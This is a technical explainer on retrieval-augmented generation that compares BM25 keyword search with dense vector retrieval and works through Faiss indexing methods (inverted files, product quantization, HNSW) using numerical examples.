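# Dense vector retrieval and keyword search in retrieval-augmented generation

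## Retrieval-augmented generation and how keyword search works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. A passage is a short piece of a document, often 100 to 300 words, that the search treats as one unit. The collection can be anything from a company's manuals to all of Wikipedia. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system searched by comparing lists of numbers that a neural network had computed from the texts. Search engines had worked for decades by comparing words, and people who build RAG systems still disagree about which kind of search to use, or whether to use both.

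### Why a model searches

Without a search step, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Lewis and colleagues noted that developers cannot easily expand or revise what the model has learned, that it is hard to see where an answer came from, and that the model may produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

Language models hallucinate partly for statistical reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from one another. They showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Retrieving a passage that states the birthday removes the need to guess, but this doesn't help when the search misses. Kalai and colleagues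 point out that most tests of language models still reward a guess over "I don't know" in that case.

Searching also lets a system keep up with events. Lewis and colleagues gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018 and asked it about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between those dates. It named about 70% of them correctly with the copy from the right year, but only 12% or 4% with the copy from the wrong year, depending on the direction of the mismatch.

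Suppose a user asks in which year the bridge at Tarnford, an invented town, collapsed. The system searches with either the question itself or a few words that the model writes, such as "Tarnford bridge collapse". The search engine scores passages against this query and returns the best few in order. The program places these in the model's prompt with the question, and the model answers "1907". Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained their system with 5 or 10 passages per question. A search agent is a language model that repeats these steps many times, deciding when it has enough information to answer.

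### The inverted index

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Reading every document for every query would be far too slow, so the engine builds a table in advance. The simplest table has a row for each word and a column for each document, with a one where the word occurs in the document and a zero elsewhere. In an example from Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a table for 500,000 words and a million documents has half a trillion cells, of which at most a billion hold a one, so at least 99.8% of the table is zeros.

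An inverted index leaves out the zeros. For every word it keeps a list of the texts that contain it, called a postings list. Stanford's *A first take at building an inverted index* gives the construction in four steps. The engine collects the documents, splits each into words, reduces the words to a normal form ("Friends" becomes "friend"), and records which documents each form occurs in. For ranking, it also stores how often the word occurs in each text. Three invented texts will serve as the collection here:

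- Text A: The Tarnford bridge collapsed in 1907 after a flood.
- Text B: The bridge at Orley is a stone bridge and the oldest bridge in the county.
- Text C: Tarnford has a market on Fridays.

The part of their index that matters for the query "Tarnford bridge collapse" has only three rows.

| Word form | Texts that contain it (number of occurrences) |
|---|---|
| bridge | A (1), B (3) |
| collaps | A (1) |
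| tarnford | A (1), C (1) |

The form "collaps" comes from a stemmer, a small program that strips endings so that "collapse" and "collapsed" share one row. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, found that stemming helped a little, raising the average score on the 15 search test sets of the BEIR benchmark from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. The score is higher when relevant texts appear near the top of the first ten results. Dropping very common words such as "the" made almost no difference.

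To answer the query, the engine looks up three rows and reads three short lists. In a collection of millions of texts, it would consider only those that appear in at least one of the lists.

### The BM25 formula

The lists show which texts share words with the query, and a formula has to put those texts in order. The standard one is BM25. Several variants exist, and on the same benchmark Lù found that five of them averaged between 39.5 and 39.9, so the choice among them hardly matters. The version below is the one in Lucene, a widely used open-source search library. The score of a text is a sum over the words of the query, and each word contributes

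rarity × tf / (tf + K)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The other two quantities are

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

K = k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length)

with N the number of texts in the collection, n the number that contain the word, and k1 and b two settings that whoever runs the engine chooses.

**Rarity.** A word that appears in few texts is a better clue to a text's subject than a word that appears in half of them. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in 100 passages has a rarity score of 9.2, while a word found in 500,000 has a score of 0.7. One match on a rare surname can therefore outweigh matches on a dozen ordinary words.

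A text that mentions "bridge" ten times is probably more about bridges than a text that mentions it once, but hardly ten times more. The fraction tf / (tf + K) saturates, meaning it rises with each repetition but never reaches 1. With K at 1.2, it is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten. A larger value of the setting k1 makes the curve flatten more slowly, so repetitions keep adding to the score for longer.

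**Length correction.** Long texts match more queries by accident because they contain more words. The engine should discount a text's word counts if the text is long because its author is wordy, but not if it is long because it covers more material. Since either may be true, the setting b controls how strongly the engine corrects for length, from not at all at b = 0 to fully at b = 1. Common values are around 0.75 for b and between 1.2 and 2 for k1.

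These two settings matter much more than the choice of variant. When Lù changed them from 1.2 and 0.75 to 0.9 and 0.4, the score rose from 50.3 to 63.8 on FEVER, a fact-checking test, but fell from 48.7 to 40.8 on ArguAna, a test of finding counterarguments.

The choice of k1 and b also affects the answers a model gives. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent that used BM25 on the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The documents vary widely in length and average nearly 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent answered 25.9% of the questions correctly with k1 at 0.9 and b at 0.4, and 50.6% with k1 at 10 and b at 1. Meng and colleagues chose the second pair by trying many values on the same questions, which inflates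 its score, but a pair already known to suit another collection of long documents (3.8 and 0.87) still reached 44.3%. Cutting the documents into passages of at most 250 words did best, at 57.2%, with k1 and b back at 0.9 and 0.4. Passages are roughly similar in length, so BM25 has much less variation in length to correct for.

### Scoring three texts

The three Tarnford texts have 9, 15 and 6 words, an average of 10. "Tarnford" and "bridge" each occur in two of the three texts and have a rarity of ln(1.6) = 0.47, while "collapse" occurs in one and has a rarity of ln(2.67) = 0.98. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, K for text A is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 1.11, so each word that occurs once in A adds its rarity divided by 2.11 to the score. The table below also shows the results for B and C, calculated the same way. A's total differs from the sum of its parts only because of rounding.

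| Text | K | tarnford | bridge | collapse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bridge collapsed in 1907) | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| B (stone bridge at Orley) | 1.65 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C (market on Fridays) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

Text A has the highest score by a wide margin. Because of saturation, three mentions of "bridge" add only 0.30 to B's score, when a single mention would have added 0.18. Length correction makes "Tarnford" count slightly more in C than in A because C is shorter.

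Now suppose A instead read "The Tarnford crossing fell in 1907 after a flood." This sentence answers the question just as well, but it shares only the town's name with the query, so its score drops to 0.22 and it comes last. B, the text about the stone bridge at Orley, comes first with 0.63. Its score more than doubles because "bridge" now occurs in only one text and so counts as rarer. That increase depends on having only three texts and would vanish in a large collection, but the drop in A's score would remain. If A also left out the town's name and used "the town's crossing", its score would be exactly zero, because a word that is absent from a text contributes nothing, and the engine would never have examined the sentence.

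### Recall and answer accuracy

A system can answer correctly after a poor search or incorrectly after a good one, so researchers measure search and answers separately. Recall@k is the share of the relevant texts that appear among the first k results, averaged over queries. *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (2025) uses this definition. If four passages in the collection are relevant to a question and three of them are in the first ten results, recall@10 for that question is 0.75. Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the whole system answers correctly. A program may check each answer for a word-for-word match with a reference, or a second language model may judge it.

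Recall depends on k, the number of top results counted. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, with the full question as the query, an embedding model (a neural network that turns texts into vectors) found 14.5% of the relevant documents in its first 5 results and 76.7% in its first 1,000. BM25 found 1.2% and 13.7% respectively, but it used the same k1 and b that worked badly for Meng and colleagues on whole documents.

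When a model cannot know the answer without retrieval, its accuracy closely follows recall. *What Should an Agent Remember* (2026) tested a small model on facts available only in a store of notes. The model scored zero without the store. When the needed fact was retrieved, it answered between 70.7% and 74.7% of the questions correctly in every condition tested, so its overall accuracy was recall times a nearly constant factor.

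In most tests, though, the model can answer some questions without the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of the questions in one test correctly. The figure is much higher for later models. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the passages held enough information for a definite answer. When the passages did not, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the passage supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training.

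Accuracy can also be lower than recall. Joren and colleagues found that models answered a fair number of questions incorrectly even when the passages contained enough information to answer them. Passages also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them.

Sometimes the search finds the answer, but it is lost before the model reads the text. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, examined questions for which the search had found every relevant paragraph and the program then had to trim the text to fit a limit. For 27% of these questions, the trimmed text no longer contained the answer. The model's responses to those questions scored 0.20 on word overlap with the reference answer, against 0.61 for the rest. Bala's limit was 160 tokens, far tighter than most current systems need, so the 27% is best read as a sign that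 the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

The developer's instructions to the model also matter. In *In RAG We Trust* (2026), a model told to answer only from the retrieved passages scored about six points lower than the same model with no passages, because it declined questions it could have answered whenever the search missed the relevant passage. When given passages that were true but off topic, it declined every time. The model could answer most of the test questions unaided, and retrieval would have compared better on questions about private or recent facts.

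A search agent's limited context space is another reason that higher recall may not lead to better answers. Meng and colleagues compared BM25 on whole documents, at its best settings, with BM25 on passages. Searching documents gave higher recall (0.647 against 0.616) but lower accuracy (50.6% against 57.2%). The agent ran out of space before answering in about 15% of cases with documents and about 3% with passages. A difference in recall between two search methods is therefore a reason to expect a difference in answers, but finding the size of that difference requires measuring the answers too.

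### Three ways to ask

Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, divide search into matching exact words, such as the name of a town, and recognising related meanings, such as a crossing that fell and a bridge that collapsed. BM25 is good at the first, and neural networks can be better at the second. There are three approaches to how a model should query a search system, and they differ in who or what recognises related meanings.

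In dense retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns the query into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The sentence about the Tarnford crossing can rank first because the encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other. Lewis and colleagues built their system this way. *AgentIR* (2026) extends the idea to search agents by embedding the agent's written reasoning along with its query, so that the vector also reflects what the agent is looking for and why.

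The language model can write a keyword query and account for related meanings through its choice of words. If it searches for "Tarnford bridge crossing collapse fell", BM25 gives the reworded text A a score of 1.15 and ranks it first again. If the first search fails, the model can try other words. Meng and colleagues observed that agents already write queries much as people do for web search engines, with names, key phrases and quotation marks.

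The system can also run both searches and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval. Merging is fairly easy because BM25, as Luan and colleagues point out, also compares vectors. It represents the query and each passage as a very long list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary and nearly all of them zero, then multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. Both searches therefore give each passage a score, and the simplest hybrid is a weighted sum of the two. Hybrid retrieval requires building and maintaining two indexes and choosing the weight.

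## How a query becomes a vector

An encoder learns to place the sentence about the Tarnford crossing near a question about the bridge by training on many pairs of questions and passages. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained DPR (Dense Passage Retriever) this way, and Lewis and colleagues used its encoders in the first RAG system. Encoders in 2026 are far larger, but most keep DPR's basic design.

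### Two encoders and a dot product

DPR has one encoder for questions and another for passages. Each starts as a copy of BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words and published in 2018. The encoder splits a text into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them. Every token starts as a list of 768 numbers, and all 12 layers of the network update each token's list using the lists of the others. DPR keeps only the marker's final list, so an eight-word question and a 100-word passage both become vectors of 768 numbers.

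The score of a passage is the dot product of its vector with the question's vector. As with BM25's much longer lists, the program multiplies matching entries and adds up the products:

score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

A network that processes the question and passage together can score the match more accurately because it can compare them word by word, but it would have to process all 21 million Wikipedia passages again for every question. DPR uses separate encoders for questions and passages, so it can encode the passages in advance, which took Karpukhin and colleagues 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors. When a question arrives, the system encodes only that question, and the Faiss library finds the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector. Many systems then pass the best hundred or so passages to a reranker, a slower network that processes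 the question and each passage together.

DPR also puts each passage's Wikipedia article title in front of it before encoding, so a passage that says only "he" or "the town" is encoded with a name.

### The loss, worked on three passages

Each training example consists of a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several passages that don't (the negatives). The encoders turn all of them into vectors, and training tries to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

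loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the positive, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the negatives, and exp(s) is e raised to the power s. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so when the positive scores much higher than every negative, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the fraction unchanged.

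Karpukhin and colleagues use the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to illustrate what they want from the encoders. The passage that answers it credits the actor Sala Baker with "portraying the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy. BM25 scores this passage for "lord" and "rings" but not for "bad guy". Two negatives can show how the loss works. The first is an invented sentence, "A guy who reviews films thinks The Lord of the Rings has a bad ending." It doesn't answer the question, yet BM25 would rank it above the villain passage because it also contains "bad" and "guy". The second is the sentence about the Tarnford bridge, which answers a different question.

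In this example a vector has three numbers instead of 768. The question's vector is (2, 1, 0), and the passages' vectors are in the table.

| Passage | Vector | Score | Share | Score after one step | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain (positive) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.27 | 3.03 | 0.76 |
| Film reviewer | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 0.23 |
| Tarnford bridge | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.01 | −1.50 | 0.01 |

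The villain passage scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, and the reviewer's sentence scores 4, so the wrong passage ranks first. The villain passage's share is 20.1 / (20.1 + 54.6 + 1) = 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.33.

Training changes the encoders' parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For the question's vector, that direction is the positive's vector minus the average of all the passage vectors, each weighted by its share. The weighted average is (1.71, 0.27, 0.75), and subtracting it from (1, 1, 0) gives (−0.71, 0.73, −0.75). Adding all of this difference to the question's vector gives (1.29, 1.73, −0.75). The villain passage now has the highest score, and the loss is 0.27.

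Real steps are much smaller, because the same parameters must also work for every other question. DPR also moves the passage vectors, pulling the villain passage towards the question and pushing the negatives away. Over many examples, the encoders come to treat "bad guy" and "villain" alike. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and a single number in a real embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name.

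### Where the negatives come from

People or existing data can supply the passage that answers a question, but the negatives could be any of the other 21 million. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the choice makes a large difference. They measured it on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, by the share of questions for which at least one of the first 5 or 20 passages contained the answer. (This is a looser measure than recall@k.)

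| Negatives for each question | Answer in first 5 (%) | Answer in first 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 |
| 7 passages that BM25 ranks high but that lack the answer | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| 7 positives of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| 7 positives of other questions in the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 |
| 127 positives of other questions in the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 |
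| The same 127, plus 128 passages from BM25 | 65.8 | 78.0 |

A batch is the group of examples that the encoders process together before each parameter update. With 128 questions and their 128 positive passages, the program encodes 256 texts, then multiplies every question vector by every passage vector to get 16,384 training pairs. For each question, the other 127 positives serve as negatives, which adds almost no computation.

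These negatives are easy because the encoders can separate a passage about a bridge from a question about a film by topic alone. Passages from BM25 are harder because they share the question's words without answering it. DPR adds one BM25 passage per question and uses it as a negative for every question in the batch. With a batch of 32, adding these passages raised top-5 accuracy from 52.1% to 65.0%, while quadrupling the batch without them raised it only to 55.8%. A second BM25 passage per question gave no further improvement.

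DPR's training used keyword search to find some of its positive passages as well as negatives. Three of its training sets came with answers but no passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the positive. They dropped the question if none of the top 100 passages contained it. Questions that BM25 handles badly were therefore more likely to be missing from the training data. The quality of the positives seems to matter less. On Natural Questions, which had human-chosen passages, using BM25 passages instead lowered retrieval accuracy by about one point.

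DPR beat BM25 on Natural Questions after training on only 1,000 questions, and it kept improving up to the full 59,000. BERT had presumably learned much of what it needed about related words before this training began.

### Training the query encoder inside RAG

DPR's training depends on knowing which passage answers each question. Lewis and colleagues showed how to go on training the question encoder with nothing but questions and answers. Their system begins with DPR's finished encoders and with BART, a language model of 400 million parameters that writes the answer. It computes the probability of an answer by adding up over the retrieved passages:

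P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is a passage's share, computed from the dot products as in the loss above, but only among the passages the search returned. The second is the probability that BART gives the answer after reading the question and that passage.

Suppose the search returns the three passages from the example with their original shares, and BART gives the answer "Sauron" a probability of 0.9 with the villain passage and 0.1 with either of the others. The total probability of "Sauron" is then 0.265 × 0.9 + 0.721 × 0.1 + 0.013 × 0.1 = 0.31. If the question's vector moves as it did in the example, the total rises to 0.71. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, so it pushes the question's vector in roughly that direction, although nobody has marked the villain passage as the right one. In general, a passage's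 share grows if BART gives the correct answer a higher probability with that passage than on average over the retrieved passages, and shrinks otherwise.

Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and BART. They kept the passage encoder and all 21 million passage vectors fixed, because any change to the passage encoder would make the stored vectors out of date. An earlier system, REALM, recomputed its vectors at intervals during training, but Lewis and colleagues got good results without doing this. The drawback is that if the passage encoder gives two passages almost the same vector, training the question encoder won't separate them.

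Training the question encoder still helped. On the development questions of Natural Questions, the system matched the reference answer 41.2% of the time with the encoder frozen and 44.0% with it trained. A second version, RAG-Token, gained more, from 37.8% to 43.5%. It computes the sum separately for each token, so an answer can draw on several passages. When it generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had most of the weight at the start of the title "A Farewell to Arms" and another at the start of "The Sun Also Rises". After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, probably because BART could complete the titles from its training.

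Karpukhin and colleagues tried something similar and gained nothing. They trained DPR's question encoder together with a network that copies the answer out of a passage, again with the passage vectors fixed, and got 39.8% on the same development questions with or without the joint training. Their loss still relied on passages marked as containing the answer, so the encoder may have had little new to learn from it. The evidence for this kind of training is therefore mixed. It also requires passing the training signal from the answer back through the language model, which developers who rent a model through a company's interface normally can't do.

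### From BERT to large language models

Leonhardt, Müller and colleagues (2023) observed in *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* that most systems of this type used the same network for queries and passages. They thought this wasteful, since queries are short and the user has to wait while the network encodes them. When they used vectors to reorder the results of a keyword search, query encoders that were orders of magnitude faster than BERT did nearly as well. The best-known embedding models have nevertheless moved towards larger networks.

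For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba turned large language models of three sizes into encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025). The table gives the encoders' scores in June 2025 on the retrieval tasks of MTEB's multilingual benchmark, a public collection of tests for embedding models. The last column gives the space that each encoder's vectors for DPR's 21 million passages would take up at four bytes per number. DPR's own vectors need 65 GB.

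| Model | Numbers per vector | Retrieval score | Space for 21 million passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1,024 | 64.6 | 86 GB |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2,560 | 69.6 | 215 GB |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 70.9 | 344 GB |

Google's Gemini Embedding, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 67.7. The number in each Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions. Increasing that count from 0.6 to 4 billion raised the score by five points, but doubling it to 8 billion added little more than one point, and the vectors took 60% more storage. The larger models also produce longer vectors, so the scores don't separate the effect of model size from that of vector length.

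In a language model like Qwen3, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so a marker at the front would take in no information from the text. Qwen3-Embedding therefore adds its marker at the end and uses that marker's list of numbers from the last layer as the embedding. The model accepts up to 32,000 tokens, hundreds of times the length of a DPR passage.

**Written instructions.** Qwen3-Embedding adds a written instruction before each query it encodes, but not before passages. The same claim, such as that cars should be banned from city centres, can therefore get different vectors depending on whether the instruction asks for supporting evidence or counterarguments, and both vectors can search the same index. MTEB includes tests that change the instruction and check whether the ranking changes as it should, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means no response. The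 three Qwen3-Embedding models scored between 5 and 12, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored −2.7. All four were much closer to ignoring instructions than to following them.

Zhang and colleagues kept DPR's loss formula but changed the score it uses. Their score is the cosine of the two vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths and so always lies between −1 and 1. They then divide the cosine by a small number called the temperature. Without that division, the loss could never get small. In a DPR batch with 255 negatives, even a perfect encoder that gave the positive a cosine of 1 and every negative −1 would give the positive a softmax probability of only 2.8%. This may be why Karpukhin and colleagues found plain cosine worse than the dot product.

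Besides comparing a query with other queries' passages, the loss compares it with the other queries in the batch and compares its positive with the other passages. More comparisons make it more likely that a supposed negative is actually a good answer to the query. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive. DPR only excluded BM25 negatives that contained the answer string, so a passage that gave the answer in other words could still be used as a negative.

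A language model wrote most of the training data. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a passage and five descriptions of people who might be interested in it. The model picked one person, a question type and a difficulty level, then wrote a query that person might ask. This produced about 150 million pairs, compared with the 59,000 questions DPR had from Natural Questions. A second round of training used 7 million pairs from existing labelled data and 12 million of the best synthetic ones. For the smallest model, leaving out the synthetic data lowered the average score across all the multilingual tasks from 64.3 to 61.2. Training on synthetic data alone gave 58.5, so the labelled data mattered even though it was a small part of the total.

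### Vectors that can be shortened

Long vectors take up space and slow down the search, and not every collection needs them. Qwen3-Embedding lets users keep only the first part of each vector. *TableSeek* (2026), which describes a system for searching collections of tables, explains that the 4B model does this with Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after Russian nesting dolls. Training computes the loss on the full vector and on several shortened versions that keep only its first numbers, which encourages the model to put the most useful information there. Ordinary embeddings don't order information this way, so shortening them does more damage.

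After the training step in the toy example, the villain passage scores 3.03 and the reviewer's sentence scores 1.84. Dropping the third number from each vector raises the reviewer's sentence to 2.58 and leaves the villain passage at 3.03. The villain passage still ranks first, but its lead is less than half as large, and in a collection of millions another passage could easily score between the two.

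The shortest vector Qwen3-Embedding offers has 32 numbers, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Cutting the 8B model's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 would reduce the 344 GB in the table to 86 GB. Query and passage vectors must have the same length for the dot product to work, but the owner of an index can shorten stored vectors without running the encoder again.

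### The models of 2026

In January 2026, Alibaba followed Qwen3-Embedding with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which can encode images as well as text but performs slightly worse on text alone. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports an average of 67.9 for the 8B version on the multilingual benchmark, compared with 70.6 for the text-only 8B model in 2025. The older models remain in use. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026), published in November, used Qwen3-Embedding to represent medical abstracts, alongside Google's much smaller EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters and returns 768 numbers, as many as DPR.

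Newer releases also handle images, which is useful for scanned pages, charts and tables that lose their layout as plain text. Google released *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) in October. On 1 December, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presented encoders with 1 and 8 billion parameters that led RTEB, a public ranking of retrieval models, at the end of November. Switching encoders normally means encoding the whole collection again, because vectors from different encoders aren't comparable. Nemotron 3.5 Embed adds images but leaves the text embeddings of its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Embed, unchanged, so an index built with the older model still works.

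Companies usually keep their training data private, even when they publish the model. In *OpenEmbed*, Xie (2026) released the data and code along with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models start from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and come close to the leading companies' models on tests with images and scanned documents. The data contains 51 million pairs from 122 datasets, and other researchers can use it to check whether a model trained on a test question or something very similar.

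## How a vector index finds the nearest passages

Karpukhin and colleagues searched DPR's vectors with Faiss, a library that researchers at Facebook (now Meta) released as open source in 2017. Faiss only stores and searches vectors. It doesn't compute embeddings, and it isn't a database that many users can write to at once. *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes about a dozen ways of arranging the vectors, called indexes, which trade accuracy, search time and memory against each other. DPR's Wikipedia collection, which has 21,015,324 passages and 768 numbers for each, illustrates these tradeoffs for the main indexes.

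### The flat index

A flat index stores the vectors one after another and compares the query with all of them. A DPR vector takes 3,072 bytes, so the whole collection takes 64.6 GB. Each question requires 16.1 billion multiplications. *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) tested several indexes on DPR's vectors and measured 457 milliseconds per question for the flat index.

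Flat search gives exact results, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the collection. At the same speed, 100,000 passages would take about 2 milliseconds, so a small collection may not need a faster method. Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, considers flat search workable for smaller collections and prototypes. Douze and colleagues say that skipping some vectors becomes important for fast search when there are more than roughly 10,000.

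### The inverted-file index

An inverted-file index saves time by grouping similar vectors. To build one with 16,384 groups, Faiss picks 16,384 starting points and assigns every vector to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps several times. The final points are called centroids, and the index keeps a list of the vectors that belong to each.

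When a question arrives, the index compares its vector with all the centroids, picks the nearest few (64 in this example), and compares the question with every vector in their lists. If all the lists have the same length, the number of comparisons is

centroids + lists searched × vectors / centroids

With lists of equal length, a search for DPR makes 16,384 + 64 × 21,015,324 / 16,384 = 98,475 comparisons. The 64 searched lists hold 82,091 vectors, or 0.39% of the collection. Including the comparisons with centroids, the index makes about 1/213 as many comparisons as the flat index. Real lists vary in length, which raises the average number of comparisons because a question is more likely to fall near a long list.

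By this formula, the best number of centroids would be about 36,700, with 73,300 comparisons. But with more centroids, a search must cover more lists to keep the same accuracy, so Douze and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide and recommend measuring.

The index can miss the nearest passage when the query lies near the border between two groups. Suppose one centroid lies at 0 on a line and another at 10, and the query lies at 4.8. A passage at 5.1 is only 0.3 away, but it belongs to the centroid at 10. If the index searches only one list, it searches the one for the centroid at 0 and might return a passage at 3, which is 1.8 away. Searching more lists makes such misses rarer but takes longer.

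This example uses distance, whereas DPR ranks passages by dot product. Faiss can turn one into the other by adding one number to each vector. It adds a zero to the question's vector and chooses the numbers for the passage vectors so that they all end up equally long. The nearest passage is then also the one with the highest dot product.

Douze and colleagues measured how search time grows on collections of up to a billion image vectors, using the fastest number of centroids for each size. When the index had to find the single nearest vector 90% of the time, search time grew as the number of vectors to the power 0.34, so a collection ten times larger took about 2.2 times as long to search. At 99%, the power was 0.45, so searching ten times as many vectors took about 2.8 times as long.

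### Product quantization

Grouping reduces computation but not memory, since all 64.6 GB must still be available. Product quantization replaces each vector with a short code. To make 64-byte codes for DPR, Faiss cuts each vector into 64 pieces of 12 numbers. For each of the 64 positions, it finds 256 typical pieces with the clustering method described above. It then replaces each real piece with the number of the closest typical piece, from 0 to 255, which fits in one byte. The codes for all 21 million passages take 1.3 GB, 1/48 of the original size. An inverted-file index adds an eight-byte identifier per passage and the centroids, for a total of about 1.6 GB.

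In a smaller example of how the index computes scores from codes, each vector has four numbers and is cut into two pieces, with two typical pieces for each position.

| Position | Typical piece 1 | Typical piece 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 1.0) |
| Second half | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.0, 0.6) |

The passage vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7) gets the code 1, 2. For the question (2, 1, 1, 2), the index computes the dot product of each half with each typical piece, which gives 2.0 and 1.0 for the first half and 2.4 and 1.2 for the second. To score the passage, it looks up 2.0 and 1.2 and adds them to get 3.2. The exact dot product is 0.3 higher, at 3.5, so another passage with a true score of 3.4 could rank above this one.

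With DPR's 64-byte codes, scoring a passage takes 64 lookups instead of 768 multiplications. Combined with the inverted file, a search makes about 5.3 million lookups. Comparing the question with the 16,384 centroids takes 12.6 million multiplications, which is now most of the work. Large indexes therefore often use an HNSW graph to find the nearest centroids, as Douze and colleagues note. Faiss normally encodes the difference between a vector and its centroid instead of the vector itself, which makes short codes more accurate.

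### HNSW

*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW), a method that links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph. The search follows these links towards the query.

HNSW adds sparser layers with longer links, because crossing a large collection by short links alone would take many steps. The bottom layer contains every vector. A setting called M controls how many links each vector has and how quickly the layers thin out. With M at 32, about one vector in 32 also appears in the second layer, one in 1,024 in the third, and so on. DPR's 21 million vectors would fill five layers, with about 20 vectors in the top one.

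The search starts from a fixed vector in the top layer. It compares the query with that vector's neighbours, moves to the closest, and repeats until no neighbour is closer. It then drops to the next layer and continues from the same vector. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far, say 100, and repeatedly compares the query with the neighbours of the closest vector it has not yet explored. It stops when that vector is farther from the query than the farthest one on the list. A longer list gives the search more chances to get out of a dead end but requires more comparisons.

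If every vector linked only to its closest neighbours, a search that began in one cluster might never leave it. To make the links point in different directions, HNSW checks the candidates for a new vector from nearest to farthest and links to one only if it is closer to the new vector than to any neighbour already chosen.

Malkov and Yashunin showed that search time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size if the links are ideal, and their tests on vectors of four and eight numbers were consistent with this. They left open whether search time also grows this way for vectors of hundreds of numbers.

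The graph's links need memory on top of the vectors, at four bytes per link. The bottom layer allows twice M links per vector, so with M at 32, the links take up to 256 bytes per passage, or 5.4 GB for DPR. The upper layers add very little. Karpukhin and colleagues set M to 512, which gives 4,096 bytes of links per passage, more than the vector itself, and brings the whole index to 151 GB. They may not have needed so many links. On a million image vectors, Douze and colleagues found that performance stopped improving beyond 64 links per vector, though those vectors had only 96 numbers.

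### Errors of the index and errors of the encoder

An approximate index can miss vectors that an exact search would find. Researchers usually measure this by the share of the k nearest vectors that the index returns. They also call this share recall@k, the same name used for the share of relevant texts defined earlier, so "index recall" is a clearer name. If an index finds nine of the ten nearest vectors, its index recall is 90%, whether or not any of the ten passages answers the question.

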